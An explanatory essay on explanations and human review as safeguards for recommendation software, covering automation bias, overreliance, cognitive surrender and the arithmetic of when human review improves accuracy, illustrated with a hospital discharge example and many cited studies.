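# Explanations and human feedback as safeguards when software recommends what people should do

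## What are the two safeguards, and what harm are they meant to prevent?

Explanation and human feedback are two safeguards that lawmakers, professions and the public commonly demand of software that recommends decisions. The software takes data about a case and computes an output, such as a recommendation to detain a defendant, refuse a loan or play a certain video next. Some outputs are wrong, and people can lose their liberty, money or health as a result. Explanation means that the software gives a reason for each output. Human feedback means that people check the output before it takes effect, or report afterwards where it went wrong. Policies rely heavily on human feedback. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites Green's review of 41 policy documents from around the world, which found calls to limit fully automated decisions and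 to keep room for human discretion.

In a hypothetical case, a nurse on a medical ward opens the patient list before the morning round. The list shows a discharge date for each patient, which software computed from the patient's age, route of admission, complaints on arrival and known medical problems. The date for a 78-year-old man with pneumonia is Thursday. The nurse knows that he lives alone up three flights of stairs and that his daughter is away until Saturday, but the software has no input for either fact. If the nurse leaves the date unchanged, the pharmacy and the transport desk will start preparing for it. The man may be back within the week and sicker if he goes home too soon, but staying too long puts him at risk of catching an infection on the ward and keeps somebody in the emergency department waiting for his bed.

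Real hospitals use tools of this kind. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at Hartford HealthCare* describes software that updates its discharge predictions every morning and sends them to clinical teams with colour-coded alerts. In *Assessing an Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Discharge Prediction Tool*, Dunn, Schmer and Truong followed 170 patients at a large urban teaching hospital. A tool had marked these patients as likely to be ready to leave within 48 hours, and case managers used it for nearly all of them.

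The nurse is a *reviewer*, someone who receives a machine's recommendation about a case and can accept or override it. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) describes people in her position as buffers between the software and those it could hurt. Her patient is the *affected person*, the one the decision is about. A *user* is someone whose own behaviour the software steers. The patient becomes a user when he scrolls through a video feed on his phone or asks a chatbot whether he can drink wine with his antibiotics, and no reviewer checks the output before he sees it.

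### Three meanings of "human feedback loop"

Human feedback can mean that a reviewer has the power to override a recommendation. The harm to prevent is then a single wrong recommendation to one person. Sterz and colleagues consider reducing such risks the main purpose of human oversight. They record the hopes behind it, including that people judge unusual cases better than software does and apply social norms that the software lacks. On the ward, the nurse helps only this patient when she changes his date from Thursday to Saturday. Next week the software will compute the same early date for the next man who lives alone, unless somebody logs her correction and uses it to change the software.

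Feedback can also mean *outcome feedback*, which tells a reviewer afterwards which answer was right. It is meant to prevent a slower harm, in which a reviewer keeps trusting the software in the wrong places for months because nothing corrects her. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that people who see the correct answer after each case can learn how accurate they are, how accurate the machine is, and how to weigh the two. Of 74 studies that Berger and colleagues re-examined, only 10 included any condition with outcome feedback, and the typical study was one session of about 30 cases with no practice.

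Hospital wards don't provide much more feedback than laboratories do. A nurse might get a monthly list of readmitted patients, but Berger and colleagues point out that late or noisy feedback obstructs learning, and a readmission three weeks after discharge is both. She will never find out whether the man she kept until Saturday could safely have gone home on Thursday.

*User feedback* consists of signals, such as clicks, ratings or complaints, that users send to the software and that change what it does next. It is meant to stop a feed or chatbot from continuing to show people material that harms them or that they do not want. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) uses the word "scrutability" for a design that lets users tell the system it is wrong. Most signals are less deliberate. For example, watching a frightening video about pneumonia to the end also sends a signal,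 whatever the viewer intended.

An organisation can have any one of these loops without the others. For example, a hospital that advertises "human feedback" may have given its nurses a button to override the software but no way to find out whether they use it well.

### What an explanation is for

A *per-decision explanation* is a statement of why the software gave this output in this case, not of how it works in general. For the man with pneumonia, it might read: "Thursday, mainly because he came from his own home and has no record of heart failure." In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) list at least five purposes for such statements and note that the people who want them have partly conflicting interests. Four purposes matter most for judging explanation as a safeguard.

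The nurse wants to know whether the date is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation is useful to a reviewer when it helps her verify the advice. The sentence about heart failure partly does this, because she can check the chart.

The patient, or someone refused a bank loan, wants grounds to object. Members of the public who took part in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) valued explanations as a way to find wrong data in their files and prepare a challenge. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," said one American participant. The usual term for this is contestability, which in *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) covers the ways operators, affected people and third parties can challenge a decision. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* adds that affected people will often also need to know their legal rights, which a list of the software's inputs will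 not include.

Developers and auditors look for faults in the software itself. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) coded 58 papers by the needs they mention, and 21 mentioned debugging or improving a model. It also lists detecting mistaken or discriminatory behaviour as a need. An auditor treats a strange reason in a single case mainly as a clue to a fault that may affect thousands of cases.

Explanations can also make staff and customers more willing to adopt a system, which is the purpose Martens and colleagues put first. This has some benefit when the software is good, but it is the only purpose an explanation can serve without containing any information.

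Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested this almost literally. They had 189 people practise choosing the best age at which to claim US Social Security, the state pension. One group got no explanations, another got explanations that added nothing new, and another got real information about what makes an age the best choice. In a later test without help, the informed group made smaller errors than the group given empty explanations, yet the two groups rated their explanations as equally satisfying. The informed group's errors were also smaller than those of the group given no explanations, but that difference was not statistically significant, although the informed group earned higher bonuses for accuracy. The participants were learning a task, so the result applies only by analogy to a nurse who checks advice.

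*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to her situation. In the study, 800 people each read one piece of machine-written reasoning about a moral scenario, and the researchers had planted flaws in many of the texts. When the reasoning skipped a critical step, 39 per cent of readers said that it contained an error, compared with 16 per cent of those who read sound reasoning. Readers who trusted the system more tended to detect fewer flaws, though this could simply be because people who spot a flaw lose trust. The researchers also varied the tone at random, so the direction of its effect is clear. Confident wording lowered detection and left trust roughly unchanged. A hospital that judged its explanations by asking staff how much they trusted them would have missed this drop in detection.

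*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason why an explanation that works for developers can fail the people affected by a decision. A developer debugging her own model wants the truth about it, but a bank explaining a refusal to an applicant would rather not give her grounds to challenge it. The common methods let the bank choose from many possible explanations of the same decision. In an example from Martens and colleagues, the bank accurately tells a woman that a higher income, a longer time in her job and a smaller loan would have got her approved, but withholds that being a man would have done so too.

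### Following the machine too much or too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of error that result: people act on wrong advice, and they overlook problems that the machine failed to flag. The nurse could send a breathless man home because the list shows Thursday. She could also fail to notice his confusion because no alert came up. Causes include the effort of checking and a high opinion of the machine.

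*Overreliance* means accepting wrong recommendations, and *underreliance* means rejecting right ones. An acceptance rate alone cannot measure either. In the hospital that Dunn and colleagues observed, clinicians who commented on a prediction agreed with it 53 per cent of the time. Whether their disagreement was underreliance or good sense depends on which patients were actually ready to leave.

*Synergy* means that a person and a machine together do better than the better of the two would alone. This is harder to achieve than it sounds. Suppose the software gets 80 of 100 discharge dates right, and a nurse working alone would get 70. If she accepts every date from the software, the pair gets 80 right, which only matches the software. If she corrects 8 of the 20 wrong dates but changes 10 of the 80 right ones to wrong dates, the pair gets 78 right. That is better than the nurse alone but worse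 than the software alone, so it isn't synergy.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation. Only 171 comparisons also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by about a third of a standard deviation. The review covers only generative AI, and its results call for some caution because AI agents did the searching and data extraction, with small checks by the researchers. But the same three researchers' conventional review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), had found the same pattern, mostly with older kinds of AI. There are exceptions. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) found that people with AI outperformed both people alone and the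 AI alone in three of seven medical studies. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than unaided people, and people did not correct enough of its errors.

A safeguard can be worth having even without synergy. If the few errors the nurse catches are the ones that would have killed someone, a hospital may gladly accept two fewer correct dates in a hundred. Average accuracy doesn't show this trade-off, so researchers studying review have to look at which errors got through as well as how many.

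### The chain of conditions

When a hospital relies on explanation and review together, the safeguard works only if the explanation is true, the reviewer reads it, she can judge from it whether the recommendation is sound, she is free to act on her judgement, and she acts correctly.

Each of these failures could happen on the ward. The explanation might cite the absence of heart failure when the recommended date actually depended on the route of admission, so the nurse checks the wrong thing and is reassured. An accurate explanation might be hidden behind a click when she has thirty patients to get through. If she does read it, she might find a column of numerical weights that she can't assess. She might see the problem but have a manager who counts overrides and wants the bed free. Or she might override the recommendation and pick a worse date.

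Sterz and colleagues reach similar conditions starting from the philosophy of moral responsibility. They argue that an overseer is effective only if she has the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and the right intentions. They single out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a setting where the staff ignore the overseer by default. These conditions may also affect one another. In an experiment on drone oversight, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash that followed than participants with a meaningful choice.

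A chain like this can fail often even when each link usually holds. If each of the five links held 90 per cent of the time, independently of the rest, the whole chain would hold about 59 per cent of the time. Real links are unlikely to be independent, so the figure only illustrates why the safeguard should not be judged by its best part. A reviewer can also catch an error without help from the explanation. The nurse does this when she remembers the stairs, relying on what she already knew about the patient.

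The patient has no part in this chain. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that work on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who operates the system and gives too little attention to whether the person being judged can understand and question it. For the man with pneumonia to contest his discharge date, somebody has to tell him that software helped set it, give him a true reason he can use, and listen to his objection before Thursday.

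## Why do people follow wrong advice from a machine?

Psychologists studied automation bias in aircraft cockpits long before hospitals had discharge software. They distinguish *commission errors*, in which people act on wrong advice, from *omission errors*, in which people miss a problem that the machine did not flag.

### The flight-simulator experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a founding experiment on both errors in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the experiment. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid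 could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 41 per cent of the unannounced events (2.44 of six), compared with 3 per cent (0.18 of six) for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65 per cent of the time, although they could have caught the mistake by glancing at the gauges or the map. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

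Even so, the aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those who worked alone. But students with the aid also overlooked events that almost nobody missed without it.

Professional pilots make these errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed a false engine fire message. The pilots had been reminded during preparation that a real fire would also show on five other indicators, but nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots correctly said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

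### The effort of checking

Following a machine that is usually right saves work. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes automated cues as a shortcut that people use instead of actively searching for information.

This leaves open whether someone who follows a wrong instruction has seen the contrary evidence and dismissed it, or never looked at it. Skitka tested this with 70 other students, who read about an emergency in which the onboard computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. Each student made 18 choices, and each time the researchers stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were. The students showed no overall preference for the computer and mostly chose the more reliable source. A similar study about a car's warning system also found no overall preference. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator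 had mostly failed to look at the contrary evidence. The comparison is imperfect, since the written emergencies involved no joystick and real gauges don't come with a stated probability of being right.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with almost 20,000 participants in total. They, too, treat the effort of checking as central. They cite an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people are more likely to trust a machine unduly when its output is hard to verify. They also describe an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues in which 93 people selected job candidates with the help of AI. Participants who examined the recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Those who saw only a single matching score for each candidate checked less, although their decisions were no worse. The nurse's list likewise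 shows one date per patient, with the reasons elsewhere.

### Attention when failures are rare

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Under the usual arrangement, the machine does the routine work and the operator remains responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator must therefore spend long periods watching for something that hardly ever happens. Colyer (2020), in *Ironies of automation*, quotes Bainbridge's objection: studies of vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a nearly unchanging source for more than about half an hour. (The operator also loses practice at the task, a problem that belongs with the evidence from real workplaces.)

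As a machine makes fewer mistakes, people get worse at catching the ones that remain. If software that recommends discharge dates were wrong about every third patient, a nurse would read each date with suspicion. If it is wrong only once a month, she has little to keep her alert for that mistake.

In Skitka's simulator, students with the aid could rely on it to find nearly all of the 100 events, and they missed many of the few it left out. Students without the aid had to find all 100 themselves. Both groups watched the same gauges for the same length of time, so tiredness alone cannot explain these omission errors.

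Some researchers call this lapse in monitoring *complacency* and distinguish it from automation bias, which they see as a fault in deciding. Parasuraman and Manzey, in a 2010 review that Romeo and Conti discuss, emphasise the overlap and trace both to shared processes of attention and decision. A second simulator experiment in Skitka's report gives some reason to keep the two separate. She taught some of the 144 students about commission and omission errors and how to prevent them. Those students made 2.59 commission errors out of a possible six, compared with 3.84 after the normal training, but they made just as many omission errors as everyone else. The extra training apparently helped students question an instruction on the screen, but not notice an event without a prompt. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" added to each instruction reduced either type of error.

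### Anchoring on the first answer

A person can check carefully and still go wrong if the machine's answer has shaped what she looks for. *Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. In an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (included by Romeo and Conti), people assessed a defendant's guilt with AI advice. Those who saw the advice before forming their own view were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Cabitza and colleagues found that showing radiologists and cardiologists the AI's answer first made their diagnoses more accurate overall but also made wrong answers more persuasive.

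Anchoring probably works partly by leading people to look for evidence that confirms the suggestion. Once the nurse has read "Thursday", she may look for signs that the man with pneumonia will be ready by then, such as a normal temperature, and find them. She would not be looking for obstacles such as the stairs to his flat. Cao and colleagues found that people were more strongly anchored when they had less time to decide after seeing the AI's suggestion. Having more time with the problem beforehand encouraged them to trust their own judgement.

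### Belief that the machine knows better

According to Aviation Today, Skitka and her colleagues suggest that people defer to computers as they would to a person in charge. Klingbeil and colleagues found that 319 participants in a game about financial cooperation relied more on advice labelled as coming from an AI than on advice labelled as human, even when the advice contradicted other information they had.

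Studies disagree about how much a person's general readiness to trust matters. Goddard and colleagues (2012) reviewed studies of older decision aids and considered this readiness the strongest driver of automation bias. Klingbeil and colleagues found instead that people who were generally more trusting followed the advice slightly less, and that trust in the particular situation was associated with following it. In a study of 223 dermatologists by Küper and colleagues, trust accounted for at most about 24 per cent of the variation in how much they relied on the AI.

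People can also follow wrong advice without having a high opinion of the machine. The students in Skitka's study underestimated their aid, thinking it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. They still followed most of its wrong instructions.

### Sharing the responsibility

People tend to put in less effort when they share a task, and sharing it with a machine may have the same effect as sharing it with a colleague. Students in the simulator who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (correlation 0.66). These correlations are high for a questionnaire measure, but they come from 39 people who answered after the flights, and some may have described the aid that way because they had already relied on it.

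Fear of blame is a related motive with less direct evidence. If the nurse changes the date and the man turns out to have been well enough to leave, she alone is responsible for the occupied bed, but if she accepts the date and he comes back sicker, she can blame the software. Students in a simulator had no manager or grieving family to answer to, so we can learn little about this motive from their behaviour. Making reviewers feel more responsible may not solve the problem. In the experiment on job candidates, Kupfer and colleagues stressed responsibility to some participants, but this did not significantly increase how much they checked.

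### Rejecting good advice

People also reject advice that would have helped them. This is called *algorithm aversion*, a term associated with a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues about people who avoid algorithms after seeing them err. First impressions can lead people either to follow wrong advice or to reject good advice. In an experiment described by Romeo and Conti, Nourani and colleagues varied whether participants saw a system's strengths or its weaknesses first. Participants who saw the strengths first relied on the system more and made more errors, while those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what the system could do.

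Part of the explanation is that some people are too trusting of machines, while others are too suspicious. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 people to identify aircraft with AI advice and found aversion to the advice mostly among those who knew least about AI. Those with moderate knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and those who knew most came closest to relying on it appropriately.

The same person can have a low opinion of a machine's advice and still rely on it, so a questionnaire about people's opinions can miss their reliance. Gaube and colleagues gave radiologists advice on chest X-rays and found that they rated it as lower in quality when told it came from an AI, but relied on it anyway.

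Another reason is that people judge advice by whether it fits what they already think. Cabitza and colleagues found that when doctors made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, some kept their first view when the AI disagreed, while agreement encouraged excessive trust later. In three studies in the review, including one with 124 police officers, people tended to accept recommendations that matched their own judgement but showed no general automation bias. Romeo and Conti are not convinced that this rules out automation bias, partly because of the radiologists who followed advice they had rated poorly.

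A nurse with this tendency would reject a correct early date for a patient who looks frail to her and accept a wrong early date for one who looks well. Telling her to trust the software less would help with the second patient but harm the first. She needs a way to tell the two cases apart, which a general warning doesn't give her.

### Chatbots and "cognitive surrender"

Users of the cockpit aid could check its short instructions against a gauge, but a chatbot explains its answer in fluent prose, and often the only way to check it is to do the thinking oneself. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested what people do in this situation in three experiments with 1,372 participants, including a small additional online sample.

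The participants answered seven puzzles of a kind that people often get wrong by answering too quickly. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Participants with a chatbot could consult it on each puzzle or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, at random, with a short justification either way.

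The first experiment involved 359 people in a university laboratory. Those who had the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed its answer 92.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 79.8 per cent of the time if it was wrong, so they distinguished only slightly between right and wrong answers.

| Condition in the first experiment | Puzzles answered correctly |
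|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, programmed to be right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, programmed to be wrong | 31.5% |

The figure of 79.8 per cent overstates the harm, because it covers only the occasions when people chose to ask the chatbot, and many people reach the same wrong answer unaided. The table is a better guide because the researchers assigned people to the conditions at random. Access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, while access to one that gave right answers raised it by about 25. Since the chatbot was wrong about half the time, people who had it still did slightly better on average than people who did not. They also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65, and it did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose.

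Shaw and Nave call this pattern *cognitive surrender*, in which people adopt the AI's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from automation bias, which they treat as a matter of specific errors, and from deliberately handing a task to a tool such as a calculator. The distinction makes sense in theory but is hard to establish from these data, because a participant who read the chatbot's justification, thought about it and found it convincing would give the same wrong answer as one who copied it without thinking. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed wrong answers less often, and people who trusted AI more followed them more often. Both results fit the theory, but they would also fit the simpler explanation that some people are better at spotting a bad argument.

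In the second experiment, half of the 485 participants had a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. Time pressure made answers less accurate, but it did not make people who consulted the chatbot noticeably more likely to follow it when it was wrong. They followed wrong advice 72 per cent of the time under pressure and 75 per cent without it.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave offered some of the 450 participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the others, but they still followed more than half of it. Because they received both the money and the feedback, it is unclear which made the difference. They also did better on a puzzle without the chatbot, with 64 per cent correct compared with 42 per cent for the others, so they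 may have caught more of the chatbot's mistakes because they were working harder.

### Is the bias a product of bored participants?

Much of this evidence comes from people who had no reason to care about the answer. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) argue in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* that this could explain a large part of the bias. They compared studies that found automation bias with studies that did not. Many of the studies that found it asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays small sums for short online tasks, to judge matters such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Others used experts doing tasks outside their jobs. When experts did their own kind of work, three studies found much weaker evidence of bias and four found none.

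This count covers a small number of studies, and Ziadeh and Knoche report nine studies with automation bias but then describe ten. Online workers and experts also differ in their knowledge of the task, not only in motivation, so an expert may catch an error that a layperson would miss however hard he tried.

Several experiments with doctors suggest that expertise and familiar work do not remove the bias. Romeo and Conti describe one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. Bond and colleagues had 30 physicians interpret recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Wrong automated diagnoses reduced accuracy from 85 to 42 per cent among specialists in training and from 86 to 27 per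 cent among other physicians. Experience gave some protection, but accuracy still fell sharply on tasks that doctors do for a living. However, no real patient depended on the answers, and in the heart study half of the single automated diagnoses were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate.

In the chatbot experiments, being online seems to have mattered little. People in laboratory cubicles followed wrong answers roughly 80 per cent of the time, about as often as online participants who were not paid for accuracy. Motivation seems to have mattered more, since money and feedback together doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong advice.

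Boredom could also build up during an experiment. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, noted that studies of this kind often ask people to make dozens of similar decisions in a row. They had 47 participants read 50 short biographies and choose the occupation of each person described, with AI predictions that were wrong one time in five. Some participants did all 50 in one session, while others did them in ten short sessions at least an hour apart.

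As the series went on, participants generally spent less time on each biography and accepted more of the AI's wrong predictions. Splitting the work into short sessions did not reduce overreliance overall. One of the two short-session groups became slightly less overreliant over time, but Zhang and colleagues treat this result with caution because so few people took part. The short sessions may not have made the task less tiresome, since participants complained about how many there were. Zhang and colleagues did not settle whether tiresome work explains the overreliance, because people might instead come to trust an AI more the longer they use it, however the work is arranged.

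Either explanation would be a problem for the ward, because the nurse reads the same list of predicted dates for about thirty patients every morning, and will do so for far longer than any experiment has lasted.

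## Does giving a person the final say make decisions more accurate or fairer?

A reviewer with the final say can make a machine's decisions more accurate by rejecting its wrong recommendations, or less accurate by rejecting its right ones. For a yes-or-no decision, which effect is larger depends on how often the machine is wrong, how often the reviewer rejects its wrong recommendations, and how often the reviewer rejects its right ones.

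### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the software on the ward answers a simpler question than a discharge date: is this patient fit to go home tomorrow, yes or no? It is right with probability *a*. The nurse accepts a share *c* of its right answers and rejects a share *k* of its wrong ones. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one always gives the right one, so:

final accuracy = a·c + (1 − a)·k

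Suppose the software is right in a share *a* of cases, and a reviewer leaves alone a share *c* of its right answers and corrects a share *k* of its wrong ones. The final decisions are then right in a share a·c + (1 − a)·k of cases. Her review therefore beats the software alone only if the errors she removes, (1 − a)·k, outnumber the errors she adds, a·(1 − c).

In an example with 1,000 patients, where a = 0.90, c = 0.95 and k = 0.40, the software gives the right answer for 900. The nurse keeps 855 of those answers and overturns 45. She also corrects 40 of the 100 wrong answers, which makes 895 right answers, or 89.5 per cent, slightly fewer than the software alone. She would have to correct 45 wrong answers to match the software. If she corrected 60 (k = 0.60), the total would be 915, or 91.5 per cent.

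The better the software, the harder it is to break even:

| Accuracy of the software alone | Share of its errors the nurse must catch to break even, if she overturns 5% of its right answers |
|---|---|
| 70% | 12% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 99% | Impossible, even if she catches all of them |

Very accurate software leaves few errors to catch, so a reviewer can lower accuracy by overturning even a small share of its right answers. If the software is 99 per cent accurate, a nurse who overturns 2 per cent of its right answers lowers accuracy even if she catches every error. People are also bad at staying alert for rare errors.

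How often a nurse accepts software's recommendations is a poor guide to the accuracy of her decisions. Suppose the software chooses between two options, is right for 90 patients in 100, and the nurse accepts 90 of its answers. If the ten she rejects are the ten errors, every patient gets the right answer, but if all ten were right, accuracy falls to 80 per cent. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows this with a similar model. Overriding at random lowers accuracy on average whenever the software is right more than half the time. A nurse who rejected one answer in 20 without looking would bring accuracy down from 90 per cent to about 86.

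Actual discharge dates are less forgiving than this, because a nurse who rejects a wrong date can still choose another wrong one.

### When some errors cost more than others

In the first example, the nurse removed 40 errors and added 45. Suppose each error she removed would have sent a patient home too sick, and each one she added kept a patient for one unnecessary night. If an unsafe discharge is as bad as ten unnecessary nights, she prevented harm equal to 400 nights and caused 45. Her review then did more good than harm, although it lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. The same would be true if the errors she removed were, on average, just over 12.5% worse than the ones she added.

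A reviewer who improves accuracy can also leave patients worse off, if the errors she adds are more serious than the ones she removes. In the second example she removed 60 errors and added 45. If the 60 were all unnecessary nights, and five of the 45 were unsafe discharges, the patients as a group would be worse off by the equivalent of 30 nights. So a hospital that defends review by arguing that some errors are much worse than others needs evidence that its staff catch the worse ones.

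### What happened in 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the conventional review that preceded *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The review reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, which allows comparison between experiments that use different scales.

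On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The effect was small and varied greatly between experiments. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI to begin with (g = +0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of the studies show the difference. The researchers used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy:

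| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people changed more of the AI's right answers to wrong ones than they corrected, for a net loss of four right answers per hundred. With the birds, they had a net gain of 17 right answers per hundred, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors, and more if they changed any of its right answers to wrong ones.

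Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake hotel review from a real one has little basis for deciding who is right when she disagrees with the AI. This is a hypothesis, since nobody randomly assigned which experiments had skilled participants. If it is right, review by hospital staff is most likely to reduce accuracy when the software outperforms them, which is also when the hospital has most reason to buy it.

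Some forms of review may still help, despite the average result. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the experiments provide little evidence about other ways of dividing the work. The researchers mostly chose tasks with a fixed set of options, and few gave participants the outcome feedback that, according to Berger and colleagues, might have helped them learn. Adding an explanation made no significant difference on average.

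Medicine seems to follow the same pattern. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies in health care, in which AI generally helped clinicians, but the pair did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. It also describes a randomised study by Guido and colleagues in which people screened cancer patients for clinical trials. Those using AI were about as accurate as those who read the charts by hand, and they took much less time.

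One way to get more out of people is to give them only the cases that the AI finds difficult. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 such questions, 76 of which the AI had answered wrongly. With one form of AI assistance, people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points on those it had answered wrongly, a rise that could easily be due to chance. The assistance did no visible harm where the AI was wrong, but it gave people little help on those questions, where their input was needed.

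### Adjusting a forecast

A reviewer can change most real-world recommendations by a little or a lot, rather than only accept or reject them. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether people make such changes well. Their 292 participants, many of them students at a technical university in Zurich, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. They worked from profiles that each gave nine facts about a student, such as favourite subject and family socio-economic status.

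Participants chose whether to get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers selected the estimates so that the two sources never differed by more than two percentiles, and told participants that the sources were equally accurate on average. They assigned 108 participants to a group that had to submit the estimate unchanged and 184 to a group that could adjust it.

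Letting participants adjust the algorithm's estimate made them choose it more often, about 73 per cent of the time rather than 66 per cent. But it also made their predictions slightly less accurate, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles rather than 17.4. The difference is statistically significant, but it covers estimates from both sources, so it doesn't show that people are particularly bad at working with machines. Participants who could adjust estimates were also more confident in their predictions.

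These participants changed 63 per cent of the estimates, but they could not tell which ones needed changing. They adjusted the worst quarter of estimates, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, 60 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the others, and they made smaller changes to them. This weakens the case for relying on a reviewer to catch even the worst errors.

This may simply be because the participants saw the same nine facts as the model. The model will underestimate a student who has an ordinary profile but does brilliantly in the test, and a person has no basis in that profile for a higher estimate either. The nurse who knows about the stairs is better placed because the software doesn't have her information. Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that expertise and access to information could change their result.

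The gain in popularity may matter more outside the laboratory. In the experiment, choosing the algorithm could not improve accuracy because the human estimates were just as good. Where an algorithm is clearly better than what people would otherwise use, letting them adjust its recommendations could improve decisions overall by persuading them to use it, even if they make some of the recommendations worse.

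### How to tell whether someone relied on the machine appropriately

In these experiments, a reviewer whose final answer matches the AI's may have reached it without relying on the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts only cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's, which requires recording that answer before the person sees the advice.

Suppose the nurse writes down a yes or no for 100 patients before looking at the screen:

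| Her first answer | The software's answer | Patients | What she does after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 70 | Keeps her answer |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches for 12, keeps her answer for 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 6 | Switches for 3, keeps her answer for 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Keeps her answer |

Suppose a doctor assessing 100 patients would be right about 76 on her own, the software is right about 90, and she is right about 85 after seeing its advice. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) recommends the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, who use two measures. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which she accepts correct advice after a wrong first answer, here 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent. *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which she keeps a correct first answer despite wrong advice, here 3 out of 6, or 50 per cent. Raising the first reduces underreliance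 and raising the second reduces overreliance, so a change that only makes her more trusting will improve one and worsen the other. Neither measure includes the four patients about whom she and the software were both wrong, and her review will not catch those errors unless something makes her think again.

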